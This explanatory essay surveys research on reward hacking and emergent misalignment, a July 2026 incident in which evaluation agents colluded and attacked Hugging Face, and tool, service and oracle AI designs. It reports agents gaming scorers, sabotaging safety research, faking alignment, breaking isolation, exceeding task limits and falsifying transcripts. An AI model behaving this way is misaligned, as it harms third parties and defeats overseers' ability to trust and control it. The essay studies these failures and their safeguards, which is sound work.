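Reward hacking is raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by making a test suite report success when the program doesn't work. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack. They took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat, using either invented documents or a prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, chosen because they allowed such cheating.

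The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they simply asked it about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they had it work on code for research into detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but some of the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks.

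In one variation, a line in the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewards had not changed, so reward alone can't explain the wider misconduct. A better explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of character cheats, and took on more of that character when training led it to cheat. Outcome training was therefore partly to blame, but developers may be able to remove much of the harm without abandoning it. The researchers planted the knowledge of how to cheat and chose vulnerable tasks, so their percentages are not estimates of how often this happens in normal training.

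### Goals in a small maze

Cheating raises a score but need not involve anything we would call a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in a setting simple enough that the best move at every step can be calculated. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, move through grids to a marked square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities. The model made ten attempts at each of ten grids for every combination of size and density.

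The model made the best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the task guided the model's moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It then reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

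Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a very small example of an end nobody gave the model, and it probably came from imitation rather than reward.

The researchers also trained a classifier to decode the model's internal representation of the grid from its activity, and it identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the decoded grid, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze. Some of that agreement is chance, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid are often equally good. The evidence that these representations guide the model's moves is also weak, because altering the activity in a single layer had no effect and the researchers could change the moves only by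 altering every layer at once.

### Are the failures coherent?

If training on outcomes produced strong pursuit of wrong goals, a system's failures should tend in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They measured incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means the model always fails in the same way and 1 means its failures have no consistent direction. They took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about an AI's attitudes to safety.

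Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became less coherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even among repeated attempts at the same question, those longer than the median were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably less coherent. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the results on the hardest were noisy. In a toy experiment, they trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more often through something like industrial accidents than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

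The measure tracks goals only loosely. In the software tasks, if a model's code passes a particular test with probability p, the total error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the incoherence for that test is p. A model that never passes because the task is too hard therefore counts as perfectly coherent, even though it may not be pursuing any goal. The measure can also miss a goal when it records how a result was reached rather than the result itself. For example, a burglar who tries a different window every night varies his methods a great deal while pursuing the same goal.

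Hägele and colleagues also say this pattern could reverse. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so the objective matched what people wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because more capable models will pursue the mistaken objective more accurately.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it got in. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards, and the one mainly responsible for what followed was a research model used only inside the company. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' conduct, using about 1,300 transcripts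 that included the agents' private reasoning. This account mostly follows METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those with these tasks. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Within hours they could produce the flag for any task. They considered these flags useless because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never built in that check.

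The agents therefore tried to make a false success look genuine. One of them assigned work to hundreds of others, making about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Agents joined in although they recognised that the attack went beyond their task. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* quotes one agent's reasoning: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

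OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation, and says that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, OpenAI adds that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put more effort into reasoning.

These failures had a clear direction, very unlike the scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues measured. Agents with many different tasks worked for days on the same obstacle. The failures fit the exception in that study, since a pass mark that nobody could earn honestly is a badly matched objective. The agents also acted fairly sensibly on a false picture of their situation, like the maze walker that headed for where it took the goal to be.

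METR's conclusions about motive warrant some caution. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the activity was missing from their data, and about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents themselves. A model's written reasoning may also leave out part of what determines its behaviour.

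### Trained drives or bad tasks?

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and the founder of LawZero, attributes this behavior to pretraining and reinforcement learning together. In pretraining, a model learns patterns of goal pursuit by imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then makes it act as if it were pursuing whatever training rewarded, and it keeps doing so after the rewards stop. Larger models trained for longer are better at searching for ways to succeed.

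Bengio expects instrumental goals such as staying in operation to follow, and he thinks both stages of training encourage self-preservation because it is so common in human writing. Agents with overlapping goals also have reason to cooperate. He stresses that words like "seek" are shorthand for behaviour and imply nothing about consciousness. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) reports that he connects the incident to Goodhart's law, by which a measure can stop being reliable once it becomes a target. As a remedy, he proposes the different kind of training behind LawZero's Scientist AI.

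The Anthropic experiment supports Bengio's combination of causes, since the same rewards had very different effects depending on how the prompt described the cheating. His argument is weakest where he treats the trained system as a rational goal-seeker and predicts its behaviour from that. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether this treatment is right for models whose parameters no longer change. Hägele and colleagues argue that very few of the systems a network could become optimise a fixed goal, and that making one that does takes considerable effort.

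Other commentators focus on the company and the tests. In The Indian Express's *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues that such behaviour is evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards, not about "an emergent will by the software". Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Mint's article emphasises incentives that reward success more clearly than stopping.

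These criticisms explain why nobody stopped the agents, and the impossible tasks explain what triggered their behavior. Neither explains why so many agents attacked another company's systems when they could have reported failure. To explain that, we need some account of what training had inclined them to do. Dignum's point about responsibility is compatible with Bengio's account of the mechanism.

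The practical disagreement is about how much developers would have to give up to prevent cheating. If faulty tasks were the main cause, developers could remove them and reward an honest "I can't do this", a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning outcome training. OpenAI could test this by rerunning the same models on the same impossible tasks with full marks for correctly giving up. If the cheating nearly stopped, the case for non-agentic designs would weaken but not disappear. As in the grid example, developers can repair each faulty incentive they find, but a more capable agent may find others first. Methods such as MONA, a form of myopic training, are meant to reduce the incentive for long schemes without requiring developers to find every loophole.

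### Goals that outlast the task

Scott Alexander, in *The Hugging Face Incident* (July 2026), suggests that training on task success instils goals at several levels. A model would "want" to succeed at its current task, to do the kinds of things that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. The July incident is strong evidence that models pursue goals within a task, since the agents spent days on their scores and ignored limits they knew about. It is much weaker evidence of goals that outlast the task, because most of the activity METR describes was aimed at getting past a scorer, and it decreased after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July.

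Some agents volunteered for experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the group information, which does not fit agents that care only about their own scores. METR notes that agents who did this sometimes believed they already faced disqualification, so they may have had little to lose. OpenAI also found that agents adopted goals from one another. If an agent can pick up a goal from a message halfway through a run, its aims can change easily, which is worrying for other reasons but is not evidence that training gave it a fixed aim.

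Evidence of a lasting goal would be stronger if the same aim appeared in unrelated tasks and in copies that had no contact with one another, even when pursuing it lowered the score on the current task. The sabotage in Anthropic's experiment comes closest, because nobody had rewarded it and it appeared in work unlike the training tasks. The single line that prevented most of the misconduct was in the prompt during training, so we can learn from that result how such a tendency forms but not how stable it is afterwards.

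As Hugging Face discovered, an agent can be dangerous without lasting goals. But short-term and lasting goals threaten a safety plan differently. An agent that cares only about its current score will fake a result when the checker is weak, but has little reason to when the checker is strong. An agent whose goal lasts across tasks might work honestly for months while its work is easy to check, and wait to sabotage a result that nobody can verify.

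## Would AI that only advises be enough, and would people stop there?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could run code and send messages without asking anyone. An obvious precaution is to use tool AI, which works out what to do and leaves people to do it. A safety plan built on tool AI works only if the advice is good enough for the plan's critical task and the people who could build agents hold off for long enough.

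### A map service for hard problems

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI in a 2012 critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such software to trick the driver, because it has no aim that trickery would serve.

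Karnofsky compared the instructions inside a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action. The tool summarises the calculation for its user, explaining what the action is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions score well. Programmers can leave out the execution if they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible for nearly all existing software. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why, and people could automate some of that collection once their reviews had shown it to be safe. He expected a general AI used as a tool to help so much with making agents safe that earlier work on the problem would no longer matter.

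The tool's calculation is the same search over outcomes that defines consequentialist cognition, with P as the score. Karnofsky's plan can therefore still work even if hard tasks require choosing by outcome, since the tool chooses an action but does not carry it out. The plan fails, however, if the score includes the summary's effect on the person reading it.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that the word "calculate" hides most of the difficulty. Even a map service can't check every route, so it needs a method for finding good ones. His harder example was the Rubik's Cube. By his account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to study the puzzle's structure and write new software, because nobody can find such solutions with ordinary human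 planning. A tool that improved on humanity's best plans, he argued, would likewise have to do original research and write its own code, even if it only displayed text in the end.

Explaining the result is difficult too. If someone asks why Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Designers could tell the system to produce plans that users understand, but then its score depends on what the user thinks. Scoring the accuracy of the user's beliefs could reward the system for telling him a truth that leads him to do something terrible, while scoring how well things turn out could reward it for telling him a useful lie.

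Yudkowsky's examples show that a careless score can make an adviser dangerous, but not that every score does. Users can also sometimes check advice without understanding it. He mentioned a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, where people could not verify for themselves how the protein would fold, but a laboratory can make the protein and look at its shape. Testing helps much less when the only test is to carry out the plan, as when the advice is to release a supposedly safe AI. Yudkowsky allowed that a planning adviser might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it was an obvious one or that building it safely would take less expertise than building a safe agent.

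### Many services instead of one adviser

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the idea furthest. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he replaced the single adviser with a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. He called this comprehensive AI services because the collection includes the service of developing new services, so it can eventually cover anything a general agent could do. Some services act without human approval, such as software that drives a car, but none needs goals beyond its task.

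Drexler's main example is engineering design. A conversational system turns the client's wishes into a rough concept, and another system turns the concept into a technical specification in consultation with the client. Further programs generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification. A library stores useful results for later projects. Other systems screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones before anyone builds anything. This is a search over outcomes, but the outcomes are the simulated properties of, say, a bridge. No component is tasked with improving itself or bringing about some preferred state of the world.

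Drexler thought people could keep control in different ways depending on the work. In basic AI research, they could set objectives, judge results, and monitor resources and flows of information without taking part in every step, so their oversight need not slow the research. Applications affect the world directly and need closer involvement, which he considered useful in itself because a design is meant to give people what they want. He expected machines to take over fast decisions such as guiding missiles. Strategic decisions allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Even a leader in a hurry could choose quickly from a short list.

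He also had an answer to the worry about manipulative advice. Suppose an adviser sends message m recommending action a. Let q(m) be the probability that the client follows the advice, V(a) the expected value of the result if she does, and V₀ the value if she doesn't. An adviser optimised for results maximises

q(m) · V(a) + (1 − q(m)) · V₀,

and can raise this by making the message more persuasive. Drexler's alternative is to optimise for results on condition that the client follows the advice, which means maximising V(a) alone. Say an honest description of a plan worth 10 persuades half of clients, an exaggerated description of a plan worth 8 persuades 90%, and doing nothing is worth 0. The adviser optimised for results prefers the exaggeration, by 7.2 to 5. The conditional adviser prefers the better plan, by 10 to 8, and gains nothing from exaggerating.

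This removes the incentive to win the client's agreement, although a message can still influence how she carries out the plan. Drexler warned that competition could bring the incentive back. If developers succeed by attracting users, the advisers that spread will be the ones people find appealing, whether or not their advice is good.

Drexler thought a unified agent would add little. It would need all the abilities of the separate services and some way to coordinate them, so combining them into one system would only hide the complexity. Separate components are easier to test, restrict and replace, and people can use some of them to look for faults in others. Rapid progress also doesn't require an agent that rewrites itself, since AI research can speed up through many specialised tools, as other engineering does.

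Drexler's scheme relies on the services not conspiring, and he thought conspiracy would be easy to prevent if the services were diverse. In the July incident, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate ended up working together. But they came from one company and were attempting similar tasks, so they had little of the diversity he asked for. The incident is evidence against using many instances of similar models as independent checks on one another, but weaker evidence against using a mixture of systems with different training and purposes.

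### Tasks that do not divide

A harder problem for Drexler is that some work can't be divided cleanly into separate tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* holds that complex real-world tasks "fundamentally require autonomous optimization under uncertainty", though it asserts this more than it demonstrates it. The claim is strongest for tasks in which each step changes what the other steps should be. For example, a team developing a battery may learn from a failed prototype that the specification was wrong, that the cause of the failure matters more than the battery, and that the remaining money should go to studying that cause. An agent that followed the whole project could change course at once. Separate services would have to pass the discovery along, and each might leave out a detail that another needed.

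Drexler replies that human organisations already handle such projects by dividing them, and that coordination can also be a service. He expected a mature system to offer a single seamless interface. This reply answers the objection about capability but weakens the claim about safety. A coordinating service that remembers the overall aim, reassigns resources and revises the plan after each setback has most of the defining features of an agent. The remaining difference is that people approve its major changes of direction, so the scheme's safety depends on how often they do so and how well they understand what they approve. Drexler acknowledged that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents.

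Since 2019, developers have invested more in single general models than Eric Drexler's picture of specialised components would suggest. The same model now writes software, proves theorems and answers medical questions. This counts against his forecast of how AI would be structured, but less against his view of safety, because he also argued that a system with broad knowledge can still work on a bounded task.

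### Why people take themselves out of the loop

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern Branwen, gives the best-known argument that AI tools will be turned into agents. Part of the argument is economic, since people want advice only as a means to results. A passenger would rather arrive than get excellent directions, and a trader would rather have the profit than a tip about a price that will last a few microseconds.

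Human approval also takes time. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest of it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, this can't exceed 1/h. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. The same limit applies to cost. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If the computing for a job costs as much today as the person who checks it, then after four years at that rate the person will account for more than 99% of the total cost. *From AGI to ASI* also predicts that the tasks that still require people will become economic bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them.

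People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes this happening in advanced chess, where players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, non-grandmasters let the program do most of the playing but won by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more victories came from human errors, including misclicks, that the opposing program could exploit. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

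An AI that only advises could even recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* considers a system asked for the most effective plan within its owner's resources. The system is one of those resources, and possibly the best one, so the most effective plan it finds may be for the owner to let it act. The owner could exclude such plans, but would then be knowingly accepting a less effective one.

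All this supports only the competition version of the necessity claim. A chess program that suggests moves finds the same moves as one that plays them, and the person's delays and mistakes account for the difference in results. The argument gives no reason to think that a tool couldn't do a critical task if people accepted the delay. It is also strongest for fast contests with a clear winner, such as trading and chess. In a year of research on detecting hidden aims in a network, a reviewer's extra day per decision might hardly matter.

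### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's other argument is more ambitious because it concerns what a system can work out, not just how useful it is. An agent can choose what to compute, which examples to learn from and what to observe next, while a tool in his sense makes the best guess it can from data it didn't select. He also gives a short proof that, with enough experience, an agent should do at least as well as a tool everywhere and better wherever acting helps, because it can always decline to act, which makes it a tool.

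A system that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a system has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which an alloy melts. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it needs on the order of a thousand to get within one degree. If it picks each test itself, always halfway through the remaining range, it needs ten. Gwern cites a similar result for a toy problem, in which choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

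However, a system can choose a test without carrying it out. The alloy system could recommend each temperature and wait for a technician, who would have only ten requests to approve. Karnofsky's tool already allowed for this, since it could identify which data would be worth collecting. Many of the other choices on Gwern's list are made entirely inside the computer, such as which parts of the input a network attends to, how long it computes, which examples it trains on, and how much it adjusts after each one. Nearly every modern language model, including base models, uses attention. If attention counts as agency, then a system can have agency in this sense without any goals about the world.

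His example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, has a similar limit. AlphaGo started by learning to predict human players' moves and became superhuman by playing against itself, exploring positions that weren't in the human games. No person could have approved every move in that training, but nobody needed to, because the games were simulated. The argument is strongest where a system must learn from many quick interactions with the real world, as in trading, hacking or persuading people online. Agents may well learn things in those fields that advisers can't, but there are also good safety reasons not to let a system experiment in them.

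The proof that the best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool also doesn't estimate how much their performance differs on any particular task. This matters because a safety plan can work with an inferior tool, as long as the tool can do the critical task.

If the training version of the necessity claim is right, developers may also aim for a tool and get something else. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The misconduct of outcome-trained agents in 2025 and 2026 makes this worry reasonable. Removing such a system's ability to act would limit what it could do directly, but it could still slant its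 advice. A tool plan therefore depends on how developers train the adviser as well as what they let it do.

### Could rules keep AI as a tool?

Karnofsky answered the objection that people would build agents anyway to outrun their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so security measures would be needed to stop them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, turned this kind of answer into a policy proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers not to build systems that are strong in all three. AlphaFold is intelligent but narrow, a self-driving car is intelligent and autonomous, and a chatbot is intelligent and general. Aguirre would regulate systems more strictly the more of these properties they combine, and would support this with limits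 on computing power and strict legal liability.

Chatbots complicate this scheme because ordinary code around the model can turn one into an agent. Regulators would have to control how people use a model as well as what its developer builds. The commercial reward for evading those controls is already considerable. *From AGI to ASI* lists a 2026 project in which AI translated a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks, and a system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. These are selected successes and don't measure how widely firms use agents, but they show what a firm would give up by using AI only for advice.

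Governments have sometimes given up dangerous technology. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and most countries have kept to it, although the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme. Giving up biological weapons was comparatively easy because armies had other weapons and no industry depended on biological ones. Giving up AI agents would be harder, because they have paying customers and an inspector outside a data centre can't easily tell whether the models inside are advising or acting.

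People could also follow a rule requiring human approval of every action without exercising real oversight, since one person could approve a thousand actions in an eight-hour day at 29 seconds each. Gwern thought that this was already happening in the American drone programme, where a shortage of pilots was turning human overseers into rubber stamps. He also noted that by 2019 the Pentagon had moved in its papers from promising human control towards weapons that people could audit afterwards. Drexler expected senior leaders to keep their authority because they would gain little by giving it up. This is plausible for presidents and chief executives, who want to stay in charge, but less so for the thousands of smaller decisions that their subordinates make under time pressure.

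### What the plan has to measure

The plan's supporters first need a list of critical tasks that people could complete with advice alone. The best candidates involve a manageable number of decisions that people can check before acting. Designing a vaccine might qualify, since laboratory tests and trials would check the advice along the way. Defending a computer network against autonomous attackers probably would not, because the defenders would have no time to read the advice.

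For each candidate task, they would then need to know how far advised people fall behind agents. The history of advanced chess suggests that this gap changes as systems improve, but chess results can't be carried over to research. A direct test would compare a model working alone, with full access to tools, with people doing the work while the same model only answers questions. Measuring the quality of the results at equal cost, and the time taken to reach equal quality, would show whether advised people are only slower or can't reach the required quality at all. If they reach the same quality but take 18 months where an agent takes six, rules have to restrain rivals for an extra year. A year is near the middle of Yudkowsky's guess of three months to two years before too many groups have dangerous AI, so without such rules the advised group might well finish too late. If advised people never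 reach the required quality, restraining rivals for longer won't make the plan work.

Whether rules could hold for that extra year depends partly on human attention, which organisations can study now. They could plant harmful recommendations among the ones their staff approve every day and see whether reviewers catch fewer of them as the workload grows and the system's advice becomes more reliable.

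## Can a system that only answers questions be both superhuman and safe?

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. It affects the world only through the people who read its answers.

An oracle can still cause harm in two ways. If it pursues a goal of its own, it may choose answers that further that goal, for instance by persuading a reader to connect it to the internet. Even if it has no such goal and answers honestly, it may propose a plan that does great harm when people carry it out, and preventing manipulation would not remove that danger.

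### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, address manipulation by assuming the worst case. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and always chooses the answer that will earn it the most reward. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, which would give it the maximum reward. Such an oracle is thoroughly consequentialist, so their designs could work even if the strict version of the necessity claim is true.

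In their counterfactual oracle, the user asks about something a machine can later measure, such as a company's share price in three months. With a small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and the system switches it off, and only then do people read the answer. Let E be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't, and let S be the accuracy score. The reward is

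R = E · S.

Suppose erasures happen 1% of the time and S runs from 0 to 1. An honest forecast would score 0.9 on average if nobody read it. The oracle could instead forecast a price so high that readers rush to buy and make it come true. That forecast would score a perfect 1 with readers but only 0.4 without them. An oracle that earned its score after people had read the answer would choose the high forecast. The counterfactual oracle expects

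- honest forecast: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009
- high forecast: 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.004

and so it answers honestly. Readers can react only in the 99% of cases where the reward is zero whatever they do. For the same reason the oracle gains nothing by talking a reader into releasing it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses this as a diagram of causes in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

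Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw them, each company made 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's forecast. For a company due to make 6, an honest forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8, while a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unread. Its error on those fell to zero, but it kept underestimating the profits of companies whose forecasts people had read.

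Users of a counterfactual oracle have to accept that kind of error. This is not a drawback when they want a warning, because people who ask about future risks hope to act on the answer and prove it wrong, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so users would not have to throw away real answers.

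The design depends on some demanding conditions. The automatic scorer must resist manipulation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how far a system may go to find out how a scorer works. After an erasure, users must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Most importantly, the oracle must pursue only its reward for the current question. If training had given it a lasting goal, it might sacrifice 0.005 of expected reward for a 99% chance of influencing its readers. The formula determines what the training rewards, but we can learn only from experiments whether the trained system pursues that reward and nothing else.

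### Answers too short to do harm

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of permitted answers. People write the list, including only answers they are confident could not lead to the oracle's release. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or it might name the n companies on a stock exchange, from which the oracle chooses the one whose shares it predicts will do best. Users read the answer and act on it. If the chosen company then ranks r-th, the oracle's reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst.

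This design can handle questions that have no obvious right answer, such as which research project to fund. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, the users fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out, even if that is a matter of opinion.

Splitting a question between several oracles can defeat a limit on message length. Suppose users trust any message of up to five bits, enough to pick one of 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and needs ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. But unless they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message that neither could send alone.

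A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own answer come true, because people read the answer before the outcome is known. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy that company's shares and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it.

Neither design can supply a long, original plan that can be judged only by carrying it out. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on erased answers, and nobody carries out an erased plan, so there would be no result to score. A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose among plans that people have already written. A laboratory could partly work around this by asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the report its own team would write after a year's research. If 1% of answers were erased, the team would do the research for about one question in a hundred and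 get the other 99 reports immediately, provided a machine could score how well a prediction matched the real report. But those reports would be no better than the team's own work, so the oracle would be superhuman only in speed.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it believes. The pretraining objective of language models is one such rule. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when the forecast does affect the outcome.

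In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The forecast is accurate only where f(p) equals p, which happens at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the forecaster gets twice the probability it gave to whatever happened, minus the sum of the squares of the two probabilities. The expected scores are then:

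| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain, which is inaccurate but makes a run very likely. It could instead have published an accurate forecast of 10%, and the bank would probably have survived. The rule alone is enough to make it prefer the run, because it rewards confident forecasts that mostly come true. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a powerful predictor with this incentive would favour a highly predictable world, and that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

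Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is accurate but another scores higher. When there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules make the highest-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. But these rules must penalize a given error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, which makes them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes, in a model where the user can also audit the forecaster.

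Changing the question a forecaster is asked can help more than changing the rule used to score the answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which policymakers impose social distancing only if a forecast puts the probability of many cases above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong. But a conditional forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can still fail to reward correct conditional forecasts. They offer two remedies, one for cases where the forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, and another that estimates how far the forecast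 was from the actual probabilities.

Conditional questions can also give a forecaster an incentive to influence the decision. Suppose an old drug cures 10% of patients and a new one cures 50%, and the doctor's AI earns a quadratic score for its forecast about whichever drug she uses. An accurate forecast has an expected score of 0.82 for the old drug but only 0.5 for the new one, so the AI gains by claiming that the new drug hardly ever works, so that she uses the old one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having two or more predictors compete in a zero-sum game. With two predictors, each gets its own accuracy score minus the other's. If both are honest, each has an expected score of zero whichever drug the doctor chooses, so neither gains by steering her. They can't gain by colluding either, as long as each is only trying to maximize its own score. In a toy environment, models trained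 this way did not learn to steer even when the environment encouraged it.

Another approach is to change how the system learns. Oesterheld and colleagues describe training that repeatedly adjusts the forecast to fit the latest outcome while treating that outcome as fixed. In the bank example, a system that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, and neither system chooses the outcome to improve its score, but whether the bank fails still depends on the arbitrary forecast the system started with.

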